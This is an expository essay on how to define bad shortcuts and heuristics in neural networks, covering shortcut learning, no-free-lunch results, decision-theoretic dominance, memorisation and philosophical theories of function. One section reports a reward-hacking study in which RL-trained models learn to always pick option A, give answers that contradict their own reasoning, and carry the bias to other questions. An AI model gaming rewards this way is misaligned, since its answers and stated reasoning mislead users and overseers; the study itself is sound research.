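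Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the small changes in adversarial examples involve real patterns in the data or, as many researchers had thought, quirks of the trained network. They took ordinary photographs and chose a wrong class for each one. They altered each photograph very slightly so that an existing network assigned it to that class, then labelled it with the same class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like mislabelled pictures, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures nevertheless reached good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

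In one version of the experiment, the wrong class depended on the right one, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animal would then have classified real dogs as cats. As *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes, the result shows that networks can learn non-robust features even when the robust ones point to a different class. In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly the features used by a network already resistant to small changes. Ordinary training on this set produced a network much more resistant than usual.

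Non-robust features are therefore good predictors on ordinary photographs, and ordinary training does not discourage their use. People object to these features because they expect a picture's class to stay the same when they cannot see a difference, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability "human-centric". They accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs", because the changes that produce them do not add or remove any feature of the data. The fault then seems to lie in the position of one particular network's boundary between classes, which comes closer to supporting the mechanism view. But people still have to decide which changes are small and what the correct answer is.

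### Heavier use than the data justify

None of the definitions so far can be applied without a second distribution, a causal model or a list of permitted changes. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, offer one that does without all three. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it alone gives the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network has a shortcut bias if it relies on the more available but less predictive feature more than the best possible classifier would:

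shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

To measure reliance, they tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of two features and compared how closely its answers followed each one. In their main experiments, the "core" feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time and the "shortcut" feature did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by enlarging it in the input by up to 64 times. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer then often relied more on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Linear networks showed little of this bias. With pictures, a standard image network relied more on a larger coloured circle than on a smaller square, even though the square's colour predicted the label better.

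This definition needs no deployment data and no failures. It does need the training distribution, because this determines how much reliance is optimal, and somebody has to choose the two features and the combinations to test. The optimum can be worked out for their data, in which each feature follows a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. If σ is the correlation between the features within a class, the best classifier adds them up with weights proportional to:

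shortcut: μₛ − σμ꜀  core: μ꜀ − σμₛ

A shortcut feature that is right 85% of the time has μₛ = 1.04, and a core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ꜀ = 1.28. With σ = 0.6, as in the experiments, their weights should be 0.27 and 0.66, a shortcut-to-core ratio of about 0.4. On a second dataset with σ = 0, the ratio should be 0.8. A network with a ratio of 0.6 therefore over-uses the shortcut on the first dataset and under-uses it on the second. The network and the accuracy of each feature are the same in both cases, so even this definition doesn't make "shortcut" an intrinsic property.

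Over-use can also be nearly harmless. With σ = 0.6, the best classifier is right 90.7% of the time. One that weights both features equally, more than doubling the shortcut's proper share, is still right 90.2% of the time, slightly better than using the core feature alone. We again need a second distribution to know whether over-use does serious damage, because that depends on whether the shortcut stops working somewhere.

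### Fewer steps

"Shortcut" can also mean a quicker way to the same answer, as it does in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). A finite-state automaton is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to each symbol it reads. A light switch is an example, since each press turns the light from off to on or from on to off. If the light starts off, one way to find out whether it is on after a thousand presses is to follow it through one press at a time. A transformer with few layers cannot take that many steps in a row, but it can count all the presses at once and check whether the total is odd.

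The paper proves that shortcuts of this kind are very common. For some automata, the number of layers a shortcut needs does not grow with input length. The paper's experiments also show that models learn these shortcuts through ordinary training.

Defining a shortcut as a computation with few steps is the most promising option for the mechanism view, because the number of steps a network takes is the same in every copy and on every dataset. To call the number small, we need a reference procedure for comparison, such as tracking a light through every press of its switch, but we need no data. However, a shortcut in this sense is a property of the mechanism that need not be a fault. Counting the presses gives the right answer for every possible series, just as n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the first n whole numbers without adding them up. A network might learn a version that works only up to a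 certain length, but it would still make no errors for users whose inputs were never longer than that.

### Formal definitions from 2026

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to combine simplicity with error by defining a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the correct rule on every training input and has a shorter description. In one example, the correct rule accepts strings that consist of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training set contains every string of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists these two strings fits the training set and may be shorter than one that compares the two halves, but it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of this kind. In another example, the network has to decide whether two marked points are exactly opposite each other on a ring. In all the negative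 training examples the points are on separate rings, so checking whether any path connects them is enough to fit the training set.

Yang and colleagues give each input-output rule a single length, so a rule shorter than the correct one must be a different rule, and must give a wrong answer on at least one input. Their definition doesn't guarantee that anyone will enter such an input. If users only enter strings of up to four symbols, the list is always right.

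The length of a rule's description also depends on the language used to describe it. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions, giving some the full written record of the calculation and others only the current subproblem. In six tests, they planted a cue in the full record that matched the answer during training but not afterwards. In one test, the answer also appeared as the result of an earlier step, so a network could copy it. The networks given the full record got at least 99.7% of new examples right while the cue matched the answer, but only between 0.3% and 14.7% once it stopped matching, when most of their answers followed the cue. The networks given only the subproblem still got between 86% and 99.7% right. The copying rule counts as a shortcut in a language that can refer to the full record, but not in one that can refer only to the subproblem,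 because it has no finite description in that language.

A simple rule is often the right one. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside a network, that suited particular tasks better than the standard ones, which favour simple rules. The search brought almost no improvement when the network sorted pictures into classes. When the network had to predict the class as a number from the same pictures, activation functions that allowed more complex rules did clearly better. This fits the ecological view of heuristics, which Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, extend from people to machines.

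Li, Gai and Zhang define a shortcut by comparing two features. They look at pairs of inputs that differ in one feature but not in the other, and ask how often the network treats the pair as different when the true labels do not, or the reverse. For a feature k:

Sₖ = E[ same(f) − same(Y) ], over pairs that differ only in feature k

Here same(f) is 1 if the network gives both inputs the same answer and 0 otherwise, and same(Y) is 1 if both inputs have the same true label and 0 otherwise. Feature a is a shortcut relative to feature b if Sₐ < S_b, and the shortcut bias is (S_b − Sₐ)/2.

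Suppose a network sorts red and green digits entirely by colour, but the correct label is whether the digit is below 5. For two inputs that differ only in colour, the network's answers differ and the labels match, so S for colour is 0 − 1 = −1. For two that differ only in whether the digit is below 5, the answers match and the labels differ, so S for the digit is 1 − 0 = 1. The shortcut bias is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the maximum. If the correct label is the colour instead, both values of S are zero, and the same network has no shortcut bias.

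Under this definition, "has a shortcut" also comes close to meaning "makes mistakes". Li and colleagues prove that if a perfectly reliable "core" feature exists, any network that is right some but not all of the time has a shortcut relative to it. This is partly because almost anything can be a feature, including the network's own answer. With that answer as the feature, the formula gives a shortcut bias of 1 even if the network is right 99% of the time, unless the network always gives the same answer. Li and colleagues say that a shortcut should also be easy to learn, but the formula doesn't include this, and they limit the rest of their analysis to shortcuts that appear early in training.

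### Teaching models to choose option A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) deliberately built a shortcut into a training set whose answers were all correct. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. In one version of the training set the correct option was always A, and in the other its position was random. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions.

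After training with the correct answer in random positions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got about 67% of the test questions right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 26% right, which is about chance, and chose A 99% of the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, despite having the same questions and rewards. The training data made the shortcut possible, but not every model learned it.

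The definitions give different verdicts on the rule "choose A":

| Definition of a shortcut | Needed besides the weights | Is "choose A" a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on other data (Geirhos and colleagues) | A second distribution and its correct answers | Yes if the positions are random, no if the answer is still always A |
| Correlation is not causal | A causal model | Unclear, since the researchers put each answer at A because it was correct |
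| Breaks under small changes (Ilyas and colleagues) | A set of permitted changes | Yes if reordering the options is permitted |
| Used more than is optimal (Hermann and colleagues) | The training distribution and a choice of features | No verdict, since solving the problem and choosing A are both always right in training |
| Takes fewer steps (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*) | A reference procedure | Yes, even where it is always right |
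| Shorter rule that fits the training set (Yang and colleagues) | The training inputs, the correct rule and a description language | Yes, in any language where it is shorter than solving the problem |

The models sometimes did the maths correctly and still chose the wrong option. In one example, a three-billion-parameter model correctly calculated that the difference between two prices was 2, which was option D, and then chose A. Another language model, acting as a judge, found that this model's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong on 66% of the test questions, compared with 6% after training with random positions. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, found 19% and 0%. The rates differ between the two checks, but both show a large increase. These results are only weak evidence that somebody could edit the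 network to remove the rule and leave the maths intact, because written reasoning is a poor guide to which parts of a network do what.

The rule also spread to other kinds of questions. On 50 questions from a general-knowledge exam, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. On a question about careers, it chose earning money by killing people in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A and in none when it was option B. Mishra and colleagues treat these results as only indicative, because the exam sample is small and the career question is a single prompt.

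They also trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the correct answers in random positions. Some models went back to choosing A about as often as the other options, but in two of its three training runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions. Mishra and colleagues warn that a model can recover its accuracy on the maths questions and still favour A elsewhere, so someone who tested it only on maths could wrongly conclude that the shortcut had gone.

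## Whether a rule can be bad on every distribution

The rule "choose A" was right on every question in one training set and on about a quarter of the questions elsewhere. Examples like this suggest a general argument that no rule is bad in itself:

1. A rule maps inputs to outputs.
2. Whether an output is an error depends on which inputs occur and which answers count as correct.
3. For every rule, there is a distribution and a task on which it is always right.
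4. Therefore no rule is bad in itself.

The third premise is true, but it proves very little. Any rule f makes no errors if the correct answer to each input x is defined as f(x). A calculator that adds 1 to every sum makes no errors if the task is to find the sum plus one, but it still gives wrong answers to anyone using it to add.

The premise is more interesting if the task stays fixed. It then means that for every rule, there is some mix of inputs on which the rule gives the right answers for the task people actually face.

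A rule's error rate is an average over inputs, so the lowest it can be is the rule's chance of error on its best input, which it reaches when only that input occurs. The restated premise therefore holds for any rule that gets at least one input right, including a stopped clock. It fails for the calculator, which gets every sum wrong and so has an error rate of 100% on every mix of sums. Some rules are therefore bad on every distribution once the task is fixed. Networks rarely learn heuristics this bad, because training would not have favoured them. The more useful question is whether a rule can be worse than its alternatives on every distribution.

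### The no-free-lunch theorem

One famous result seems to rule this out. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that all learning algorithms do equally well on average over all possible tasks, and people call this the "no-free-lunch" theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a precise version. Suppose there are two possible labels, a finite or countable set of inputs, and a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. A learning algorithm A turns a labelled sample S into a rule. To draw a task at random, choose for each input separately the probability that its label is 1, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Then for every algorithm A and every distribution P(x):

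E[ error of A(S) on inputs outside S ] = 1/2

The average is over both the random tasks and the samples drawn from them. A fixed heuristic counts as a learning algorithm that ignores its sample, so the theorem covers it too.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate a simpler version with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N). Someone has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. The two remaining kinds can have four combinations of labels, and three ways of predicting them do as follows:

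| Prediction for the two untried kinds | Error if NN | If NT | If TN | If TT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, N (the pattern continues) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| T, T (the pattern reverses) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The averages are equal because the six known labels carry no information about the other two. Each untried kind is equally likely to be tasty or not, so any prediction about it is wrong half the time.

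Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that nobody should read the theorem as advocating a uniform distribution over problems. He puts more weight on a formula that holds for any distribution. In the simplest case, where labels are not random, it is:

P(c | d) = Σ P(h | d) · P(t | d) · M(h, t)

Here d is the training data, h is a rule the learner might produce, t is a possible true labelling, and M(h, t) is 1 if h has error c when t is true and 0 otherwise. The learner's performance depends on how closely P(h | d), which describes only the learner, matches P(t | d), which describes only the world.

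This supports the relational view of learners, but it doesn't make every learner equally good, because that also requires every labelling to be equally likely. Wolpert argues, in the related case of algorithms that search for the best option, that knowing the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't tell us which algorithm to use, because the algorithms tie again when we average over all possible distributions of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer a similar argument from his earlier work by pointing out that weighting all distributions equally needs justification just as weighting all problems equally does, and they see no reason to accept either.

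### Compressible data and learning guarantees

Real labels are also very unlike random ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Very few random strings of bits have short programs. The chance that a random string has a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in a million for k = 21.

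A classifier that predicts labels well can compress them, since a label it gives a high probability takes fewer bits to record. Suppose a classifier gives 90% probability to one of two labels for each of 1,000 inputs, and is right 900 times. Recording the labels using these predictions takes about 470 bits instead of 1,000. If describing the classifier takes 200 bits, the total saving is over 300 bits, which would be practically impossible with random labels. Goldblum and colleagues did this with trained networks on photographs and on tables of data, counting the bits needed to describe the networks. The savings were large enough to reject the idea that the labels were uniformly random.

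They also found that networks favour simple patterns even on data they were not designed for. Image networks did well on tables of data, including airline delays, after the researchers turned each column into a pixel. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained language models were more likely to produce simple sequences.

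A learner that expected patterns to reverse would do badly on nearly every dataset people care about. The failure would still depend on a feature of the data, but one that real datasets share. This argument helps much less with biased heuristics, because word overlap is also a simple pattern. Goldblum and colleagues' argument concerns tasks that a learner cannot learn, which they distinguish from unusual test inputs on which a trained network fails.

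Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a different reply. They accept that no algorithm that takes only data can do well on every task that some other algorithm can learn. But many standard algorithms also take a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user considers promising. One such algorithm picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training sample. If there are |F| candidates and n independent training examples from one distribution, its expected error satisfies:

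expected error − error of the best candidate ≤ √( ln|F| / 2n )

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.019 on any distribution. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the *most* training errors comes equally close to the worst candidate. The first algorithm is therefore better whenever the best and worst candidates differ by more than the two gaps combined.

The no-free-lunch theorem still holds, because with random labels every candidate is wrong about half the time, so choosing among them doesn't help. Wolpert objects that these guarantees include errors on inputs the learner has already seen, which his theorem excludes. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this often makes almost no difference. For example, if there are 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and the learner has seen fewer than a million examples, including the seen inputs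 changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

These guarantees do not transfer easily to neural networks, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. A large network can represent almost any rule, so its set of candidates is far too large for the bound to be useful, and much of its preference for some rules over others comes from the training procedure. The bound also applies to ways of choosing rules, and a bad way of choosing may still produce a good rule.

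### Rules that another rule dominates

Decision theory has a precise notion of a rule that is worse than another everywhere. Let θ stand for a possible state of the world, and R(θ, f) for the expected loss of rule f in that state. A rule g dominates f if:

R(θ, g) ≤ R(θ, f) for every θ, and R(θ, g) < R(θ, f) for at least one θ

A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. If a rule that is always right were available, it would dominate every rule that sometimes errs, so a fair comparison includes only rules that use the same resources. Admissibility also depends on the set of states. If the set includes every possible task, no fixed rule dominates a different one, because the two disagree on at least one input and each answer is correct in some task.

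Take the earlier example of Steve, and suppose that everyone who fits his description is either a librarian or a farmer. The possible states are the two towns, one with equal numbers of each and one with twenty farmers for every librarian. The error rates for people who fit the description are:

| Rule | Equal town | Farming town |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "librarian" | 20% | 83% |
| Answer "farmer" | 80% | 17% |
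| Answer "pilot" | 100% | 100% |
| Look up the town, then answer | 20% | 17% |

Each of the first two rules dominates "pilot", but neither dominates the other. The last rule dominates all three, which is essentially Tversky and Kahneman's case for using base rates. But people can use it only if they can find out which town Steve lives in.

The statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that admissible rules are closely related to priors. In its simplest form, his complete class theorem has three conditions:

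- There are finitely many states.
- People may choose between rules at random.
- The set of achievable risks is closed and bounded below, so that the best risks are actually achievable.

Then every inadmissible rule has an admissible rule that dominates it, and every admissible rule is a Bayes rule, meaning that it minimises the average risk Σ π(θ) · R(θ, f) for some prior π over the states. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it minimises the average risk for a prior that gives every state positive weight.

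The proof is easy to picture with two states. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the two states. Choosing between rules at random fills in the lines between the points, which makes the set convex. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge, where a straight line can touch the set without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives the prior. For example, "librarian" is the better of the two simple answers if the equal town has a prior probability above about 53%.

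With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions and may have to include limits of Bayes rules. For example, the sample average is admissible when the noise is normally distributed, but no ordinary prior produces it exactly. It is the limit of Bayes rules as the prior gets weaker, just as some simple heuristics are limits as a prior gets stronger.

Dominance therefore gives "bad on every distribution" a clear meaning. A dominated rule is not the best choice under any prior that gives every state positive probability. But whether a rule is dominated depends on the states considered, the loss and the alternative rules. For example, if a measuring instrument is unbiased, adding 1 to the average of its measurements increases the expected squared error by 1 whatever the true value is. But adding 1 is the right correction if the instrument reads 1 too low.

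It is also hard to find an example among the heuristics networks learn. Answering "no" whenever A contains a negation that B lacks would correct some of the word-overlap rule's mistakes. But it would give the wrong answer for "I don't doubt that she left" and "She left", which the original rule gets right. The new rule may be better on most text, but it doesn't dominate the old one.

### Answers that cannot all be true

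Some errors are visible without any data about the world. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice. They found that 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right in any population, because everyone in the first group is also in the second. (Some critics reply that people take "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist, in which case the two answers do not conflict.)

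Incoherent probabilities like these are also dominated in the technical sense. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability that Linda is a bank teller and 40% that she is a feminist bank teller. Someone else gives 30% to both. Scoring each probability by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 or 0, and adding the two scores gives:

| What is true of Linda | Error for 20% and 40% | Error for 30% and 30% |
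|---|---|---|
| She is not a bank teller | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| She is a bank teller but not a feminist | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| She is both | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The coherent answers score better in every case. Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set does better under this score whatever happens. Incoherence is therefore the best candidate so far for a fault that does not depend on the distribution. Identifying it still requires interpretation, because we must know that the outputs are probabilities and that one question covers only some of the cases the other covers.

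Researchers use the same idea to test language models' forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how much a trader could gain from the inconsistencies. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate when scored against the real outcomes.

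A model's answer can also contradict itself. Mishra and colleagues trained a model to choose option A, and in one answer it worked out the right number and then chose a different one.

However, incoherence does not identify the rules that people call biased heuristics. Entailment is transitive, which means that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. The word-overlap rule always respects this, because if A contains every word of B and B contains every word of C, then A contains every word of C. It treats "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" as equivalent, which is wrong but consistent. (It fails a different test, since it accepts that "I don't care" entails "I care".)

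An incoherent rule may also be more accurate than a coherent one. If three answers cannot all be true, at least one is wrong, but the other two may be right. Overestimating how likely someone is to be a feminist bank teller causes no errors on questions that never mention feminist bank tellers. We can infer from a contradiction that at least one answer is wrong, but not how often users will encounter that error.

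### Memorising and generalising circuits

Memorisation looks more promising as a sign of a bad rule that researchers could find inside a network. The clearest examples come from grokking, in which a network first gets all its training examples right but does badly on new ones, then gets the new ones right too after much more training. A typical task is addition modulo a prime number, with only some of the possible sums in the training set.

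Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that two circuits compete during this process. One memorises the training examples, and the other computes answers by a method that also works on new ones. A network can reduce its training loss by increasing the correct answer's logit, which is the final score it gives that answer. Training usually also penalises large weights, so it favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger logits for the same total size of weights. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, but the generalising circuit is more efficient and eventually replaces it.

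The two circuits' efficiency can be compared without reference to the test data, but the generalising circuit is not always the more efficient one. A memorising circuit has to store more as the training set grows, so Varma and colleagues hypothesise that it becomes less efficient, while the generalising circuit does not. The two should then be equally efficient at some critical training set size, and below that size, training should favour the memorising circuit. In their experiments, networks that had already learned to generalise returned to low test accuracy after further training on a small enough dataset, which they call "ungrokking". Near the critical size, some networks learned to generalise only partially. Both results support their explanation.

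A memorising circuit can be perfectly accurate, too. There are only 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add modulo 113, and a circuit that stored all the answers would never be wrong. (Other researchers have suggested that subnetworks inside language models compete in a similar way.)

Memorisation is also harder to define in a language model than in a network that adds numbers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, list several definitions, including repeating training text word for word and giving an answer that would change if a particular example were left out of training. They adopt a third definition, poor generalisation to questions unlike those seen in training. Like Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, this one needs a second distribution.

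Hong and colleagues looked for the difference between reasoning and memory inside several language models. They averaged each model's internal activity over questions that need reasoning and subtracted the average over questions that need memory. They used another language model's ratings to sort one large set of questions into the two groups. Pushing a model's activity in the resulting direction improved its answers to reasoning questions, while pushing it the opposite way improved its answers to memory questions, so the better mode depended on the question.

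### Why rare examples may need memorising

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a general reason why a learner that does not memorise may be less accurate. Feldman assumes that the data contain many subgroups, most of them rare, such as photographs of an unusual breed of dog. Many subgroups will then appear exactly once in a large training set. A single example is not enough to establish whether its label is right or whether the example is typical. But if the subgroup comes up again, that label is usually the best guess, so ignoring it reduces accuracy.

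Let α be the frequency of a subgroup, which is unknown in advance, and n the number of training examples. The expected frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once in the training set is:

τ₁ = E[ α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ] / E[ α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ]

In Feldman's simplest model, all examples of a subgroup share a label, and failing to fit a training example that is the only one from its subgroup adds about τ₁ to the learner's expected error. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 training examples are the only ones from their subgroups. If τ₁ is about 1 in 10,000, a learner that gets all 2,000 wrong loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy on new data. If τ₁ is 1 in 10 million, it loses 0.02 points. Whether memorising is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the rare cases come up again.

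Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested this on image networks. They measured how much more likely a network was to classify an example correctly if it had trained on that example. Training without the examples for which this difference was largest reduced accuracy on new images more than training without the same number of randomly chosen examples. This is good evidence that some memorisation is useful on ordinary data, although it can still be harmful for other reasons, such as privacy.

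### Editing a network by its loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorisation from other abilities by removing the parts of a network's weights with low loss curvature, averaged over many texts. Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values in a given direction. A single memorised example has high curvature in certain directions, but these directions differ from one example to another, so each looks nearly flat on average. Directions that matter for many texts keep a high average curvature.

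For each weight matrix W, they approximated the curvature from two averages:

F ≈ E[ g gᵀ ] ⊗ E[ a aᵀ ]

Here a is the activity entering the matrix, g is the gradient of the loss at its output, and ⊗ combines the two averages into one larger matrix. Each average has main directions, each with a strength. Pairing an output direction with an input direction gives one component of W, and multiplying their strengths gives its curvature. If the strengths were 9 and 1 for the outputs and 3 and 1 for the inputs, the four components would have curvatures of 27, 9, 3 and 1. The researchers kept components in descending order of curvature until they had at least 60% of the total, so in this example they would keep only the first.

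They applied this to three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters and publicly available training data. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance:

| Ability | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
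| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit removed most of the recitation, but it also removed some correct arithmetic and many true facts. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy hardly changed on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the rarest type, the chief executives of companies. Feldman argues that a learner should memorise rare cases like these. The edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

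The same kind of edit improved an image network. Merullo and colleagues had given 10% of its training images random labels, so the memorised answers were mostly wrong. After the edit, the network reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 82%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. In both networks, few examples relied on the low-curvature weights, but removing those weights helped only where the examples were mostly mislabelled. Merullo and colleagues caution that some low-curvature weights may hold precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised examples.

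Merullo and colleagues computed the curvature from training data, using about 20 million tokens from collections used to train the language model and 10,000 training images for the image network. They did not need to know which texts the language model had memorised to compute it, but they used that information to choose which layers to edit. A different collection of text could give different averages, which might put the same weights on the other side of the cut. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image generators, a different measure, curvature with respect to the input, can indicate when a model starts to memorise, but not how often it copies a particular image.

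Merullo and colleagues also tried an edit that used only the weights to decide what to remove. It split each matrix into components and dropped those with the smallest singular values, which measure how strongly each component affects the output. On the seven-billion-parameter model, it worked about as well as the curvature edit, reducing exact recitation of memorised training passages to 3.0%, compared with 3.4%. It did worse on famous quotations in a smaller language model and on the image network. It also had settings to tune, including which layer to edit and how much to remove. Still, this is some evidence that, once researchers have chosen those settings, they can find the weights a network uses for recitation without computing anything from its data. Whether to remove those weights depends on what users want from the model, such as not reciting a copyrighted passage or remembering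 who runs a company.

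## Malfunction, misfire and mismatch

A heart that cannot pump enough blood seems faulty in any environment. If a network's components could malfunction in the same way, "bad" might describe a component itself, without reference to a distribution. But to say that a part malfunctions, we have to know which of its effects is its function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, yet we wouldn't call a heart faulty if it pumped normally in silence. Philosophers disagree about what makes an effect a part's function.

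### Two accounts of function

One account defines function by history. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce, while the thumping made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Larry Wright with the first developed philosophical defence of this idea, in the 1970s. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X results in Z, and X is there because it results in Z. Under the first condition, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. The second condition is too broad. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, conducting electricity would count as the function of his grip.

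The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replaced these conditions with a requirement about selection. Millikan uses the term "proper function", which she explains in *Biofunctions*. A part has a proper function if it descends, by some kind of copying, from earlier parts whose effects helped the lineage survive in competition with alternatives. It keeps that function even if it cannot perform it, so a deaf ear still has the function of hearing. Millikan adds that a part with no defect may also fail because the conditions that supported its ancestors are missing. She also stresses that a proper function is a standard but not a value judgement. A mosquito whose mouthparts cannot pierce skin is malfunctioning, even though this is not bad for the people it would have bitten.

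The other account leaves history out. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins questioned the common assumption that functions explain why a part is there. On his account, an investigator chooses a capacity of a larger system to explain, and a part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. Clouds therefore have the function of producing rain in the rain cycle, although the cycle has no purpose and cannot malfunction. Millikan points out that we could analyse a washing machine's capacity to clean clothes, to rattle the dishes in a nearby cupboard or to warm the room. The machine does not determine which of these to explain, or which inputs and surroundings to allow.

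In a network that uses the word-overlap rule, the attention heads that match words contribute to its capacity to get most MNLI pairs right and just as much to its capacity to get swapped pairs wrong. On Cummins's account, both contributions are functions of those heads, and "bad" applies only when someone prefers one capacity to the other.

The philosopher Carl Craver accepts this dependence on the investigator. In *Functions and Mechanisms* (2013), he argues that functional descriptions in neuroscience ultimately depend on an observer's decisions about what matters in the system. In *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* (2020), Dewhurst and Isaac reply that Craver cannot make functions depend on a perspective and still treat the hierarchy of mechanisms as fully real, because researchers use functions to decide what counts as a mechanism and which parts belong to it.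 If they are right, the boundaries of "the circuit for this error" also depend partly on which error a researcher set out to explain.

A function can depend on a choice of goal without being arbitrary. Marcel Weber's *How Objective Are Biological Functions?* starts from the standard analysis, in which a function is a relation between a part, an activity, a type of system and a goal such as survival. Once someone chooses the goal, experiments can show whether the part contributes to it. Cummins's account can even allow for a kind of malfunction. A weak heart may pump enough blood only when its owner takes medication, so it contributes to circulation but fails under the conditions someone has specified as normal.

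Malfunction isn't intrinsic, even if history provides a standard that no investigator has to choose. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself that forms by chance. Swampman's heart has no ancestors, so on the historical account it has no function and cannot malfunction. Fred Dretske similarly imagined a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a duplicate of his old car. The needle of its "gas gauge" does not move, but Dretske denied that the gauge is broken, because nobody designed it to do anything.

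A proper function is therefore not intrinsic by David Lewis's duplicate test. A random number generator could in principle produce the same weights as a trained network, but those weights would lack the history that an ordinary copy inherits from the original. Many people find the Swampman result hard to accept, and some philosophers reply that science should classify things by what they can do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the failed kidneys of people on dialysis would then not count as kidneys.

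### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving object it sees. In a pond, this usually gets it fed. If an experimenter rolls a dark pellet past, the frog snaps at that too and gets no food, but it is unclear whether its visual detector made an error.

Millikan interprets the detector's signal by looking at the systems that use it. The frog's prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her view the signal means "frog food" and is false when a pellet triggers it. Neander instead interprets the signal by what causes it. The frog's visual system has never been able to respond to nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected it for doing so. She therefore takes the signal to mean roughly "something small, dark and moving", which is true of the pellet.

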